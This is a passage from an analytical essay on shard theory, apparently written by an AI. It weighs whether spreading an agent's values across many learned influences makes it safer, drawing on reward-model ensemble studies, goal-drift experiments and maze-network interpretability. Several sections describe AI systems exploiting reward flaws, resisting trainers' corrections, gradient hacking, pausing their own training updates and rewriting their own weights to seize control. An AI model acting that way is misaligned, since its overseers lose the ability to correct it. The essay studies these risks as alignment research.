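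| 5 | 67% | 0.2 | 0.18 | 0.31 |
| 20 | 99% | 0.2 | 0.09 | 0.29 |
| 100 | almost 100% | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.28 |

With a hundred independent shards, the intended share is nearly certain to be close to 20 per cent. If the shards have a correlation of 0.5, most of the spread remains however many there are. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, use the same formula for the average error of a panel of AI judges. They convert it into an effective number of judges, n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ). With a correlation of 0.5, a hundred judges are equivalent to about two independent ones.

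Correlation between shards also weakens the claim that at least one will probably be intended. Suppose there are a hundred shards, each with a 20 per cent chance of being intended. If they form independently, the chance that none is intended is about one in five billion. Now suppose that half the time a common cause, such as a flaw in the rewards, determines whether all of them are intended or none are, and that otherwise they form independently. Any two shards then have a correlation of 0.5, and the chance that none is intended rises to 40 per cent.

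Turner has a reason to care about the spread, because his preference for the sure 10 per cent implies that he values a tenth of the future at more than a fifth of the whole. Someone who valued the future in proportion to their share would have no such reason. Valuing a share by its square root would fit Turner's preference. On that scale, one shard is worth 0.2 on average and a hundred independent shards are worth about 0.45. A hundred shards with the common cause are worth about 0.32, so the correlation removes about half of the gain from having more shards.

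The calculation also assumes that every shard is equally likely to be intended, but Turner expected his agent's diamond shard, the intended one, to be among the strongest that training produced. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that the strongest shard is intended. If it directs everything, the average value on the square-root scale is 0.9. If it directs 60 per cent and the rest goes to many small shards, a tenth of which are intended, the average falls to about 0.74. The small shards preserve some intended value if the main shard turns out to be wrong, but even a fairly risk-averse person might not think that worth the lower average when the main shard is probably right.

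If small shards drop out at the handshake, an agent with more shards can be less likely to keep an intended one. For example, one agent might have ten shards of 10 per cent each, and another a single shard of 40 per cent and sixty of 1 per cent each. If the cutoff is 2 per cent, the first agent keeps all ten shards and has an 89 per cent chance that at least one is intended. The second starts with 61 shards but keeps only one, so its chance is 20 per cent.

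Having more shards also makes it more likely that one of them is harmful. If each independent shard has a 1 per cent chance of steering towards something people would find terrible, a hundred shards have a 63 per cent chance of including at least one that does. If the shards divided resources among themselves, that shard would get a share too. Turner treats the unintended shares as merely wasted in his arithmetic, which is reasonable for shards that steer towards staples or chess. This assumption works less well when one shard's project can spoil another's, as when diamond-making in his own story gets rid of humanity.

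Another reason Turner preferred many influences is that he thought it substantially easier to get part of an AI's motivation exactly right than all of it. That is plausible, but that part would still have to survive alongside the rest. One critic asked him how a shard with a distorted version of human values would be corrected before the agent's values became stable, since pursuing that version to the limit would be catastrophic. Turner called the critic's questions great points but didn't offer a mechanism for correcting such a shard.

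### Proxies that fail together

Wentworth objected that if no shard matches the trainers' intention exactly, some actions will exploit all the shards' faults at once. He expected this because conditions that make one proxy fail will probably make many others fail in similar ways.

For example, an agent might have separate shards for sparkle, hardness, clarity and a cut shape. Glass satisfies some of these, but moissanite, a form of silicon carbide, satisfies nearly all of them, since it sparkles more than diamond and is almost as hard. If moissanite is cheaper to make, an agent that adds the shards' bids may make it instead of diamonds, and a fifth shard for brightness would only add to that preference. These shards all track diamonds in ordinary life because diamonds have all these properties, so they fail together when another material has the same properties.

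Averaging across a group can't remove an error that every member shares. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) gives a simple case in which several AI models vote on an answer. If each model is right 84 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, a group of ten is right 99.9 per cent of the time. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the group's accuracy can't rise above about 92 per cent, however many models vote.

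Searching for a high score makes this worse, because the plan with the highest score is often one whose score is too high. Afrin and Shihab put a limit on the effect. Suppose an agent considers K plans and picks the one with the highest average score from J judges, each with a typical error of σ. Leaving aside errors that are the same for every plan, and assuming errors with tails no heavier than a bell curve's, the chosen plan's score exceeds its true quality by at most

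√( 2 · v · ln K ), where v = σ² · ( 1/J + ρ · (J − 1)/J )

on average. If shards are the judges, the limits in units of σ are these:

| Shards | 1,000 plans | 1,000,000 plans |
|---|---|---|
| One | 3.7 | 5.3 |
| A hundred, independent | 0.37 | 0.53 |
| A hundred, ρ = 0.5 | 2.6 | 3.7 |

A hundred independent shards reduce the possible exaggeration to a tenth of what it is for one shard, but if the shards have a correlation of 0.5, they reduce it by less than a third. A much longer search cancels this smaller reduction. Searching a million plans with a hundred correlated shards is as risky as searching a thousand plans with one shard.

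It would help if the agent could notice that its shards were wrong, but Afrin and Shihab prove that disagreement among judges can't reveal an error they all share. If every judge overrates moissanite by the same amount, their scores are exactly what they would be if moissanite really were that good. Detecting the error takes an outside measure of quality or an assumption about how the judges err. Pope's ensemble of slightly different ideas of a diamond could therefore produce constant disagreement about cut and polish without revealing that all of them count moissanite as diamond.

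### Values that steer the search

Turner accepted that shards would be imperfect but denied that the agent would exploit the imperfections. He described a diamond-seeking AI whose internal test for diamonds mistakenly responds very strongly to plans that produce certain diamond-shaped colonies of bacteria on the third Tuesday of the year. If the AI ever considered such a plan in detail, its diamond shard would strongly influence it to carry the plan out. But the AI understands its own workings well enough to predict this. It also predicts that the plan would produce bacteria and no diamonds, so it has no reason to start thinking the plan through.

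The general claim is that values steer the search for plans rather than being its target. Turner illustrated this with a mother who wants her son to take school seriously. She could make him care about working hard, or about doing whatever she would judge to be working hard. If he cares about her judgement, he has a motive to look for plans that fool her, so her judgement would have to be sound for every plan he could imagine. If he cares about working hard, he has no such motive. When he thinks of a scheme that would impress her without any studying, the lack of studying counts against it by his own standards.

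Turner conceded that anyone who picks the best-looking of several options tends to pick one they have overrated. Someone choosing among three research projects might undervalue the second because they were in a bad mood when they thought about it. He expected a shard-based agent to still make errors of that size but to avoid extreme ones. In terms of the formula above, he argued that the agent would not sample plans blindly and would avoid regions where it expected its scores to be unreliable.

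He also argued that a value does not need to be reliable in every situation. A man might be kind everywhere except in one holiday home, where he becomes violent. If he knows this and isn't there now, he can stay away and try to change. An AI might similarly avoid a situation in which one of its shards would misfire.

The bacteria case depends on the AI having a second way to tell what a diamond is. Its model of the world classifies the bacteria correctly, so the AI can recognize the shard's defect. In the moissanite case, the AI's whole concept of diamond may include moissanite. If so, the AI predicts accurately, gets what it wanted, and has no mistake to avoid.

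One critic objected to Turner that a programmer who wants diamonds, as the programmer understands them, may end up with an AI that wants diamonds as the AI understands them. The programmer would then see the AI as exploiting a loophole when, by the AI's standards, it had found an excellent new way to make diamonds. The critic thought Turner had obscured this conflict by describing everything from inside the agent. Another critic argued that, if the imperfection is large enough, an AI that cares about someone's verdict will manipulate that person, and an AI with faulty values will compete with people for resources.

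Turner replied to the first critic that their disagreement came partly from unclear writing. He had no objection to an agent that rates its options. For example, he might compare five things to do with his brother and choose the one that sounds most fun, without making a high fun rating his only goal in life. This clarifies what he was arguing against but doesn't answer the critic's main point. Turner's reply covers errors that the agent can recognise by its own standards, whereas Wentworth's example, a shard that values convincing fakes, is an error only by the trainers' standards.

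In a related exchange about redundancy, Turner pictured a liking for candy as a few thousand subshards, built up by tens of thousands of rewards. One makes the person reach for candy in view, another makes them plan to get some when hungry, and a third makes them salivate on hearing the word. Deleting the third, changing the hunger level that triggers it, or changing its trigger word from "candy" to "sweets" would hardly matter. But replacing the concept of candy with that of a flower in every subshard would produce someone who eats flowers. The critic replied that a rating system made of a billion weighted patterns would also survive the loss of a few. Such redundancy protects a value against losing parts, but not against a fault in the concept that all the parts use.

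### Ensembles of reward models

Researchers have tested whether several imperfect reward models are harder to exploit than one, though these reward models were outside the agent. A common way to train a language model is to collect human comparisons between pairs of answers, train a reward model to predict which answer people prefer, and train the language model to get high scores from the reward model. If training continues long enough, the scores often keep rising while the answers get worse. An ensemble combines the scores of several reward models in the hope that their errors differ.

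In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained groups of five small reward models on the same data, varying only the random seed. They used a much larger reward model in place of human judgement. In some runs they mislabelled a quarter of the comparisons, because human raters disagree at about that rate. They compared three ways of combining the five models' scores, which were the average, the lowest score, and the average minus a penalty for disagreement among the models.

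When the language model picked the best of up to 12,500 answers and the labels were noisy, the average could still be exploited and quality eventually fell, which didn't happen with the other two rules. All three rules beat a typical single reward model, by up to about 75 per cent in final performance. When the researchers trained the language model by reinforcement learning, the two cautious rules reduced the exploitation, but preventing it also required a small penalty for moving away from the original model. With a single reward model, that penalty had to be 20 times larger and lowered performance considerably.

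Averaging the members' scores corresponds to adding up bids, which is roughly how Turner expected shards to combine. Taking the lowest score works much like a veto, which he expected shards not to have. So the number of members gave less protection than a rule that let one low score override the others. Going from four members to five also made little difference in most cases.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a less optimistic conclusion using real human preferences. They pretrained five language models at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, which also changed which part of the text each model saw. They made five reward models from each. On familiar data, the 25 reward models of a given size for a task were almost equally accurate. On new outputs they diverged, and two reward models with different pretraining gave their highest scores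 to different answers from the same 16 more than half the time.

That diversity helped in one test on summaries. When a typical single reward model did the scoring, the language model's best-scoring output beat the original model's output 85.3 per cent of the time. An ensemble whose members shared their pretraining raised this to 87.3 per cent, and one whose members were pretrained separately raised it to 90 per cent.

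But all the members shared some errors. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained an assistant against an ensemble of reward models pretrained separately, about half of its answers ended up as lists, compared with about 8 per cent of both preferred and rejected answers in the human data. Summaries doubled in length and copied twice as much from the source. When the reward was for factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that training moved the outputs so far from the original data that every reward model extrapolated wrongly in the same direction.

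Shards in one network are less independent than these reward models, because they share their pretraining, their concepts and the trainers' rewards. Later work on ensembles that need less compute gives mixed evidence on how much sharing matters. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) compared three separate reward models with a single network that had three small output layers, and found similar results. But *UMM-RM* (2025), in a review of earlier work, describes a comparison in which ensembles with adjustable parts throughout the network prevented exploitation better than ensembles that differed only in the last layer.

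Using models from different developers doesn't remove the errors they share either. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a language model to solve grade-school maths problems. The reward was the average verdict of four models from different families, one of which was the model being trained. Accuracy rose at first, then later fell while the average verdict kept improving.

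Afrin and Shihab measured the overlap. A panel of four reward models, judged against a fifth from another family, had an effective size of only about 1.5. They also formed every possible panel from five judges and had each panel choose among up to 32 answers to maths problems. The full panel chose a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than single judges did on average, and it overestimated the quality of its choices much less. None of the other rules they tested for combining scores clearly beat a plain average at finding correct answers, including taking the lowest score, which had helped Coste and colleagues. The model that wrote the answers was very small and solved only 3 per cent of the problems, so the comparison between rules is weak evidence.

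*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) is more encouraging about averaging. It proves that an ensemble reduces exploitation by bringing the average score closer to the true reward. Adding members helps only while it narrows that gap, and errors the members share keep it from closing.

These experiments support Wentworth's premise that proxies trained on the same feedback fail together. They are weaker evidence for his conclusion, because the language models were under pressure to find whatever scored highest and had no values of their own that would have led them to reject a bad but high-scoring answer. Turner would liken these models to the second child, who cares about his mother's verdict. To test Turner's reply, someone would have to find an agent with several learned values and check whether it avoids situations in which those values would mislead it.

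### Losing one value

Wentworth's other objection was that even if an intended shard gets a share, that share may be worthless if something important is missing. He cited Yudkowsky, who imagined a mind with nearly all of human value except boredom, the wish not to repeat the same thing forever. Such a mind might find the single best experience and replay it until the end of time. On this view human value is fragile, meaning that leaving out one component can destroy nearly all the worth of the result.

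Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) prove a version of this claim in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In their model, people care about L features of the world and always prefer more of each, but limited resources force trade-offs among them. An AI receives a fixed goal that includes only some of these features and pursues it as far as it can. If the world settles into a stable state, every feature left out of the goal ends at its lowest possible level, because the AI can always give up a little more of that feature to increase one that the goal includes.

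That alone need not be a disaster. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell find the exact condition under which it is one. For any level of human welfare, the possible states at least that good must form a compact set. Loosely, this means that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or worse than that level. The condition holds, for instance, if each increase in a feature adds less and less welfare relative to the resources it takes. When the condition holds and an omitted feature can fall low enough, welfare eventually drops below any given level, whichever features the goal mentions and whatever method the AI uses.

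The minimum level to which a neglected value can fall can greatly affect welfare. Suppose people divide 100 units of resources between pleasure and novelty, and their welfare is the sum of the natural logarithms of the two amounts. An equal split gives a welfare of 7.8. An AI that cares only about pleasure will reduce novelty to its minimum. If that minimum is 1 unit, welfare falls to 4.6, which is bad but bearable. If it is 0.01, welfare falls to zero, and if it is 0.0001, to −4.6.

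If the AI has a weak novelty shard with 1 per cent of the total weight and diminishing returns like those in people's own welfare, it will give novelty 1 unit, so welfare is 4.6 however low the minimum is. With 10 per cent of the weight, the shard would raise welfare to 6.8, not far below the best possible. Fragility therefore partly supports Turner, because it makes even weak shards valuable if they represent something the others omit. This depends on diminishing returns, as the handshake does, because with linear utilities the weak shard would get nothing.

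On Turner's version of the argument, one intended shard is enough to secure part of the future, but if Yudkowsky is right, the shards together have to cover every value whose absence would be ruinous. Suppose there are ten such values and each shard comes to care about one of them at random. Ten shards would have a 0.04 per cent chance of covering all ten values, 22 shards a 30 per cent chance, and 44 shards a 91 per cent chance. This is a reason to want many shards even without risk aversion, but it applies only if the shards differ in what they care about. Forty-four shards from a curriculum that rewards only three of the values would cover at most those three.

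Turner distinguished two possible meanings of the claim that an AI must care in exactly the right way. The first is that its values must let it judge every conceivable plan soundly, which he thought hopeless and unnecessary. The second is that the outcome might be very sensitive to how the intended shards influence decisions, so training would have to get many "niceness parameters" right. He found this plausible and thought the task might be very hard. The theorem is about the second kind of problem. An AI whose values omit a feature will neglect it even if the AI avoids fooling itself, because the omission isn't an error in how it judges its plans.

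Turner could object that the theorem assumes a fixed goal pursued to the limit, which doesn't describe an agent guided by shards that switch on and off. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that a changing goal can do better. In one of their remedies, a person repeatedly replaces the AI's goal with one that includes the features people currently care about most at the margin. Small improvements as measured by each new goal are then real improvements, as long as the AI doesn't waste resources and the person updates the goal quickly enough. If the AI can also keep the features left out of the goal unchanged at each step, a suitable sequence of goals leads to the best possible state.

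Shards might do some of this without a person. Boredom, for example, grows stronger as novelty becomes scarce. But Turner's agent gives up this kind of arrangement at the handshake, and a value left out of the final utility function can't return when it is needed. So the theorem's conditions, which are unlikely to describe the agent before the handshake, describe it fairly well afterwards.

### Coffee and boredom

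Turner meant his coffee example to show that human values aren't fragile in this way. Wentworth answered that liking coffee isn't a view about what the world should contain, so it gives people nothing to fight over.

The example also doesn't meet the theorem's second condition. Having no coffee makes the world a little worse for people who like it, and that is the most harm a lack of coffee can do. But a life with no novelty at all may not be worth having. Turner and Yudkowsky could therefore both be right about their own examples, and neither example shows which kind of value is more common. An AI needs to get values like novelty right, and it may not be obvious beforehand which values those are.

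Another difference is that neither coffee drinkers nor their neighbours control the world. Someone who dislikes coffee lets other people grow it, partly because they couldn't stop them and partly because they care somewhat about what others want. If that person controlled every field on Earth, coffee drinkers would depend entirely on the second reason. The person could lack a taste for coffee without doing harm, as long as they cared about other people. Turner assumes this concern when he imagines an objector who shares all of a coffee drinker's values but disapproves of their coffee. That is why he can say the coffee drinker would still get a great deal out of a world the objector shaped.

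Part of the disagreement comes from counting at different levels. Turner said that removing a single subshard wouldn't be catastrophic, and Wentworth offered boredom as a counterexample. But in Turner's account of candy, a value consists of thousands of subshards, and boredom is presumably a whole value of that kind. Losing one part of it, such as impatience with a song heard too often, would leave the rest in place, whereas Yudkowsky described losing all of it. Having thousands of subshards makes the accidental loss of a whole value less likely if training built that value, but it doesn't help with a value that training never rewarded.

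## Whether values hold while training continues

For most of the diamond story, Turner's AI is still in training. Further updates could change the strengths of its shards long before any values handshake, and a shard that has lost its influence by then will have little effect on the outcome. Turner lists three ways this could happen. Later updates might strengthen a rival shard. New situations might activate different shards from the ones that governed the AI in training. Or some shards might cause a sudden change to the AI's own weights.

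### Updates that strengthen a rival shard

Turner's example of a rival is the power-seeking shard. Power helps the AI get diamonds, so the diamond shard itself bids for plans that gain power, and when those plans earn rewards, the power-seeking shard grows too. A diamond shard of strength 95 is 19 times as strong as a power-seeking shard of strength 5, but if additive updates then strengthen each by 85, it is only twice as strong. If growth is proportional to size, as in the two-layer model, both grow by the same factor and the diamond shard remains 19 times as strong.

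An AI whose diamond shard dominates its decisions has a reason to keep that shard dominant. Turner suggests that it could try updates on an isolated copy of itself, with several copies of the current model watching, and reject any change it can't interpret. If it saw a harmful update coming, it could briefly set the size of the training step to zero. If a harmful update got through, the AI could return to a saved copy if it still wanted to, and a tripwire set up in advance would restore that copy even if it didn't.

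These precautions are simpler when one shard dominates, because the AI can check whether the updated copy still chooses diamonds. When influence is spread across many shards, the balance can shift without any shard being damaged. Suppose an agent has a hundred shards of strength 1, and thirty of them favour gaining power. If rewards triple the strength of those thirty, their share of the total rises from 30 per cent to 56 per cent. The other seventy are as strong as before, so a tripwire designed to detect damage to any of them would not go off.

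Whether the seventy shards would resist depends on how their bids combine. If bids add up, seventy small bids count for as much as one large one, and the agent will avoid the drift if its planner predicts it. If a shard bids only when its predicted loss is large enough, perhaps none will bid, because each shard loses almost nothing from each update. Some shards could also gain from updates that weaken others, as a shard for shiny objects might from an update that weakens the diamond shard.

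On the other hand, if an update distorts an agent's one dominant shard, no other shard is strong enough to oppose the result. The precautions also work just as well for a proxy shard, so concentrated influence can make unintended values last longer too. For example, an AI dominated by a shard for things that look like diamonds would reject the updates its trainers made to correct it.

The diamond shard's "job security" doesn't require the AI to have foresight, but one commenter worried that it might not hold. In that case, only the AI's desire to preserve its concept of diamond would stop training from replacing that concept with stranger but more effective ones. Turner agreed that this was possible. If the commenter is right, a great deal depends on how early the AI acquires that desire.

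### Learning the flaws or learning self-protection

A reader of Turner's post described two ways training could go, starting from the same diamond shard and imperfect rewards. In the first, the AI learns how its trainers assign rewards, including their mistakes. It exploits those mistakes, which strengthens a shard for whatever the trainers actually reward. That shard leads the AI to exploit more mistakes, until it overtakes the diamond shard.

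In the second sequence, the AI comes to endorse its desire for diamonds, and plans to keep it, before it learns about the mistakes in the rewards. Once it learns about them, it foresees that exploiting them would change what it cares about, so it chooses not to. It goes on valuing diamonds even though the rewards are still flawed.

One participant accepted the argument but expected the AI to learn the flaws first. Gradient hacking, in which an AI deliberately influences its own training updates, seemed to this participant a very advanced ability that training would reinforce only weakly. Learning the trainers' habits is simpler and directly rewarded.

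Another expected the opposite order, because the AI already has to model its own shards to predict what it will observe. Pretraining has probably also taught it about addiction, an example of value drift in people. It has much less information about how the trainers assign rewards, and knowing this would help it with fewer other predictions.

A further reply was that self-protection is extremely easy here, because the AI mostly has to keep pursuing diamonds as it already does. Policy gradients partly support this, since they reinforce only what the agent actually does. In the simple model with one lookalike shard, each encounter with a fake strengthens that shard, on average, in proportion to

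p · (1 − p)

where p is the probability that the agent approaches the fake. This is about 0.106 when p is 0.88 and about 0.010 when p is 0.01. An agent that nearly always walks past fakes therefore cuts the growth they cause by about nine tenths. But it has to recognise the fakes and have some reason to avoid them. A diamond shard that simply makes no bid for a fake won't stop the lookalike shard from leading the agent to it.

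Turner has tried something similar on himself. When a friend praises one of his posts, he thinks about the careful work that led to it, so that the praise will reinforce careful thinking more than a desire for approval. He admits he has no tight argument that this works.

The two sequences also leave out the period before the AI has learned either lesson. A lookalike shard can start growing from the first few rewards for fakes, even if the AI has no model of the trainers. The AI will protect whatever mix of values it has when it begins to protect them, so if the lookalike shard is already as strong as the diamond shard by then, the AI will protect both.

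It is also uncertain how much the order of learning matters. One commenter argued that very large networks may depend less on what they learn first, because each update changes them only slightly and strengthens every part that contributed to a success. But the commenter added that larger networks usually train on more data, which might cancel this effect. If the order does matter, researchers may be able to study it in smaller systems. Turner cites *Let's Agree to Agree*, which found that image classifiers of different designs learn their examples in much the same order. This is encouraging, although learning to classify images is very different from learning to protect one's values.

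Some language models have acted to preserve their existing values during training. Even when this succeeds, the values may still change somewhat. A reader commenting on Redwood Research's blog considered a model that consistently behaves as its trainers want in order to protect a hidden goal. Training then checks only that the goal still produces this behaviour. Random noise, or a penalty that favours simpler networks, could alter the goal in other ways, and no reward would correct the change. For example, a desire for diamonds could become a desire for crystals without changing the model's behaviour in training.

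### Values traced through post-training

Developers usually train a language model further after pretraining. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers. Preference optimisation usually follows, and it makes preferred answers more likely than rejected ones. Turner's robot also learns by imitation before its trainers start rewarding it.

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tracked the opinions that models expressed during both stages of training. They trained four models with 3 to 8 billion weights and at intervals asked them 550 questions, five times each, on 11 topics such as immigration and abortion. GPT-4o estimated the probability that each answer supported the topic, opposed it or was neutral. Two of the researchers checked a hundred of these classifications and agreed with 92 per cent of them.

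Their main measure is the change in a stance's average probability between the start and end of a training stage. For preference optimisation, they built a dataset of 9,453 prompts, each with one answer in favour of a position and one against, and they could choose which answer training would prefer. These are some of the results on immigration for the smallest model:

| Training | Stance measured | Change in probability |
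|---|---|---|
| Imitating WildChat, a set of real conversations with chatbots | Neutral | +0.38 |
| Imitating Alpaca, a set of machine-written instructions and answers | Neutral | +0.01 |
| Imitating Alpaca | Support | +0.15 |
| PPO, preferring support | Support | 0.00 |
| PPO, preferring opposition | Support | −0.02 |
| SIMPO, preferring support | Support | +0.15 |
| DPO, preferring support | Support | +0.53 |

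Imitation had a large effect early in training. On WildChat, the neutral stance came close to its peak after only 9 per cent of the training steps. The models also picked up opinions from data that nobody had chosen for its opinions. About 72 per cent of the relevant WildChat examples were neutral, and 67 per cent of those in Alpaca were supportive.

Of the three methods, PPO is the closest to Turner's plan because it is a policy gradient method, and it barely changed the model's stance. But Bhatia and colleagues attribute this to a penalty for moving away from the model produced by imitation. When they weakened the penalty, the stances drifted more. Turner's story doesn't include a restraint of this kind.

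DPO, which adjusts the model directly from pairs of answers, greatly strengthened a stance that was already common. When the preferred answers took a rare stance, the model moved only part of the way towards it. This is some evidence that a stance that is common early on can stay common. SIMPO stops adjusting the model once it favors the preferred answer by a fixed margin, which may be why it had a smaller effect than DPO.

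Bhatia and colleagues describe the drift from training on ordinary preference data as minimal, because the preferred and rejected answers usually took similar stances and differed mainly in style. "Minimal" seems a little strong, since on climate change PPO raised the probability of support by 0.20 and SIMPO by 0.27, both more than imitating Alpaca did on immigration. Still, a 2026 post by Josh Engels and others, which Bhatia and colleagues cite, reports that supervised fine-tuning also drives the safety properties of Google's Gemini models.

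The study does not distinguish between a change in the relative weight of a model's values and the loss of one. If support for a policy falls from 40 per cent of answers to 20, the model may have the same leaning but more weakly, or it may have lost that leaning and give supportive answers for another reason. Researchers could investigate this by measuring how quickly a little retraining restores the old stance.

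The study also can't show how many learned influences changed. Models that imitated WildChat became more neutral on every topic, probably because the dataset's answers came from a chatbot that usually avoided taking sides. A single habit of hedging could therefore explain all 11 changes, much as narrow training can cause broad misbehaviour (emergent misalignment).

### Contexts that activate different shards

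Values can also appear to change when the weights stay the same. In Turner's example, the diamond shard governs the AI during training, but situations after release activate the power-seeking shard more strongly. One reader of *Value drift threat models*, an essay on how a self-improving AI could lose its values, argues that a rapid and permanent change of environment is enough to cause drift. The AI would have to extend its values to strange situations before it could decide whether it approved of the result.

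Spreading influence across many shards can protect an agent's values. Suppose a single diamond shard of strength 50 competes with a single power-seeking shard of strength 30, and each has an independent 10 per cent chance of being dormant in a new situation. The power-seeking shard will govern the agent in 9 per cent of new situations. If the same strengths are instead divided evenly among fifty diamond shards and thirty power-seeking shards, each with the same independent chance of being dormant, an average of 45 diamond shards and 27 power-seeking shards will be active. The chance that the active power-seeking shards outnumber the active diamond shards is negligible.

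The protection disappears if the diamond shards are all dormant at once. For instance, all fifty might activate only when the AI recognises that a diamond is involved, and so stay dormant while it negotiates for a mine. Turner expects training to make the diamond shard activate very broadly. He also imagines a cap on each shard's activation, which would stop a rival from suddenly dominating but wouldn't activate a dormant diamond shard.

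### Agents drawn away from an assigned goal

Experiments on goal drift test something close to this second threat. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, had four language models from 2024 manage a portfolio in a simulated stock market. The instructions gave each model a goal, such as minimising the emissions of the companies it invested in. Over 30 simulated quarters, the model received emails from dissatisfied stakeholders, articles about more successful competitors and unrelated technical questions. If it began to drift from its goal, it saw articles praising the new strategy. None of these messages contained a direct instruction to change the goal.

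The drift score is the share of its budget that a model invested in line with its goal when it was not under pressure, minus the share when it was. A fall from 80 to 60 per cent gives a score of 0.2. When the instructions only stated the goal, average scores over 20 runs ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for models told to maximise profit, and from 0.25 to 0.37 for models told to minimise emissions. Telling the models that the stated goal was their only goal reduced drift significantly in every case. In the hardest setting, the best agent, based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens (fragments of text).

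In another version, a model was instructed to pursue profit temporarily as a step towards reducing emissions. Once it reached a target, it was supposed to invest in cleaner companies and sell the polluting ones. All four models drifted more after pursuing profit for longer, although the amount varied a lot. This resembles how Turner's power-seeking shard forms, since in both cases an agent keeps pursuing something it first pursued as a means to something else.

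These experiments don't change the models' weights, and the original goal stays in the instructions throughout. The models therefore drift because the text that accumulates after the goal gains influence relative to it, not because they lose a value they learned in training. Arike and colleagues found evidence that a growing tendency to continue patterns in that text causes part of the drift.

Different patterns of behavior can also produce the same average score. Suppose a model invests its whole budget in line with its goal when there is no pressure. A score of 0.5 could then mean that it split the budget evenly in every run, which would suggest shared influence. It could also mean that the model followed the original goal completely in half the runs and abandoned it in the other half, which would suggest that one influence or the other took over each time.

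Newer models are much harder to pressure in this way. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) used a similar trading simulation and found that most of the leading models it tested were generally robust. But when a model took over a history in which a weaker agent had already drifted, it often drifted too. A model's tendency to prioritize its main instructions over other text poorly predicted whether it would resist. The weights again stayed the same, so the experiment measures a shift in influence and doesn't test whether the model could lose a learned value.

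*Inherited Goal Drift* also points out that resistance to drift has risks, because a model that held on to its goals would hold on to bad ones too. Models currently have difficulty keeping a goal over a long task, which limits how well they could carry out a long deception.

### Seizing control through self-modification

Turner's third threat, the "internal coup", could succeed during a brief lapse in a dominant shard's control, because a change to the weights can outlast the situation that led to it. Suppose the dominant shard is dormant in one in every 1,000 decisions in which the AI could edit itself, and a rival shard always makes the edit when this happens. Over 3,000 such decisions, the chance of a coup is about 95 per cent. A tripwire that restores the old weights would help a great deal, provided the edit didn't also remove the tripwire.

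When influence is spread across many small shards, no single shard can take control in this way, but a majority can. If a hundred equal shards simply add their bids, 51 of them could support deleting the other 49 and nearly double their shares of influence. A majority of 26 could then delete the remaining 25, and so on until only two were left. If the planner predicts these later rounds, many shards may bid against the first deletion, since they are likely to be deleted eventually. Simple shards that respond only to a diamond or a game might not respond to such a prediction.

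An AI could also lose values by building a successor. *Value drift threat models* imagines an AI with a thousand shards, one of which happens to be exactly aligned with people. It builds a new AI with a somewhat different thousand shards, and that AI builds another. Shards for gaining power and making tools persist because they are useful in almost any environment. Concern for people may not persist, because each successor has a slightly different concept of it and nothing outside the AI corrects the difference. The AI might notice and stop the process, or it might regard the change as moral progress, as people now regard the rejection of slavery.

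The shards that are active while an AI designs its successor may also be unrepresentative of the rest. The essay compares this to people who care about fun but leave it out when they write moral philosophy. It adds that shard strength may follow a power law, with a few very strong shards and many weak ones. If the strongest of a thousand shards has strength 1, the second 1/2, the third 1/3 and so on, the top ten have 39 per cent of the total strength. If strength instead falls with the square of the rank (1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on), they have 94 per cent. An agent with a thousand values could therefore pass on only a few of them.

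One commenter expected reflective stability to apply only to an agent's most central goal, and was unsure even of that. Suppose a dominant shard that protects itself has a 99 per cent chance of surviving each new generation, while a small shard has a 90 per cent chance. Over twenty generations, the dominant shard has an 82 per cent chance of surviving, and each small shard has a 12 per cent chance. If an agent starts with ten small intended shards that survive or disappear independently, there is a 73 per cent chance that at least one remains. If there is also a 10 per cent chance that the dominant shard was a proxy from the start, the chance that it was intended and survives falls to 74 per cent, almost the same as for the small shards. But the dominant shard would still direct most of the agent's decisions, while a single small shard might be too weak to influence the handshake.

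## What has been found inside trained networks

Researchers have looked for competing influences inside existing networks, though nobody has measured the strength of a shard in an AI like Turner's. When a network processes an input, each layer computes a list of numbers, called activations, and passes them to the next layer. A direction is a particular pattern in those numbers. Researchers can add a direction to the activations or remove it, without changing the weights, and see whether the output changes.

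A direction that changes what a network does when researchers add a large amount of it may have little to do with the network's ordinary decisions. Similarly, a sleeping pill will put almost anyone to sleep, but most people fall asleep every night without one. To get evidence that a direction normally governs a decision, researchers have to remove it or change it by an amount that occurs naturally.

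### The cheese and the corner

Turner supervised the first direct test of shard theory on a trained network. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examines a network that moves a mouse through mazes. Another team had trained the network with PPO on 100,000 mazes, rewarding it for reaching a piece of cheese. In every training maze the cheese was within the 5 × 5 block of squares at the top right, so heading for that corner earned much the same reward as heading for the cheese. When the cheese could be anywhere, the mouse went to it in some mazes, but in others ignored it and went to the corner. The cheese was the intended goal, and the corner was a proxy for it.

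The useful mazes have a decision square, where the routes to the cheese and the corner diverge. In about 5,200 of these, the mouse reached the cheese 71.4 per cent of the time. Mini and colleagues could predict the outcome 82.4 per cent of the time from two distances, cheese to corner and decision square to cheese, each measured both in steps and in a straight line. That is over a third fewer errors than always guessing that the mouse will reach the cheese. So the choice depends on the situation, as shard theory predicts, although these distances leave much of it unexplained.

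A planner built only to reach the cheese quickly would count steps and ignore the straight-line distance. Because the straight-line distance also helped to predict the choice, Mini and colleagues conclude that seeing cheese nearby activates the pursuit of it, much as a nearby bag activates the wish for pretzels. The evidence for this is rather weak. Leaving out the straight-line distance lowers the accuracy of the predictions only to 81.7 per cent. The researchers also compared thirteen networks trained with cheese regions of different sizes, and in four of them this distance had no effect or a slight effect in the opposite direction.

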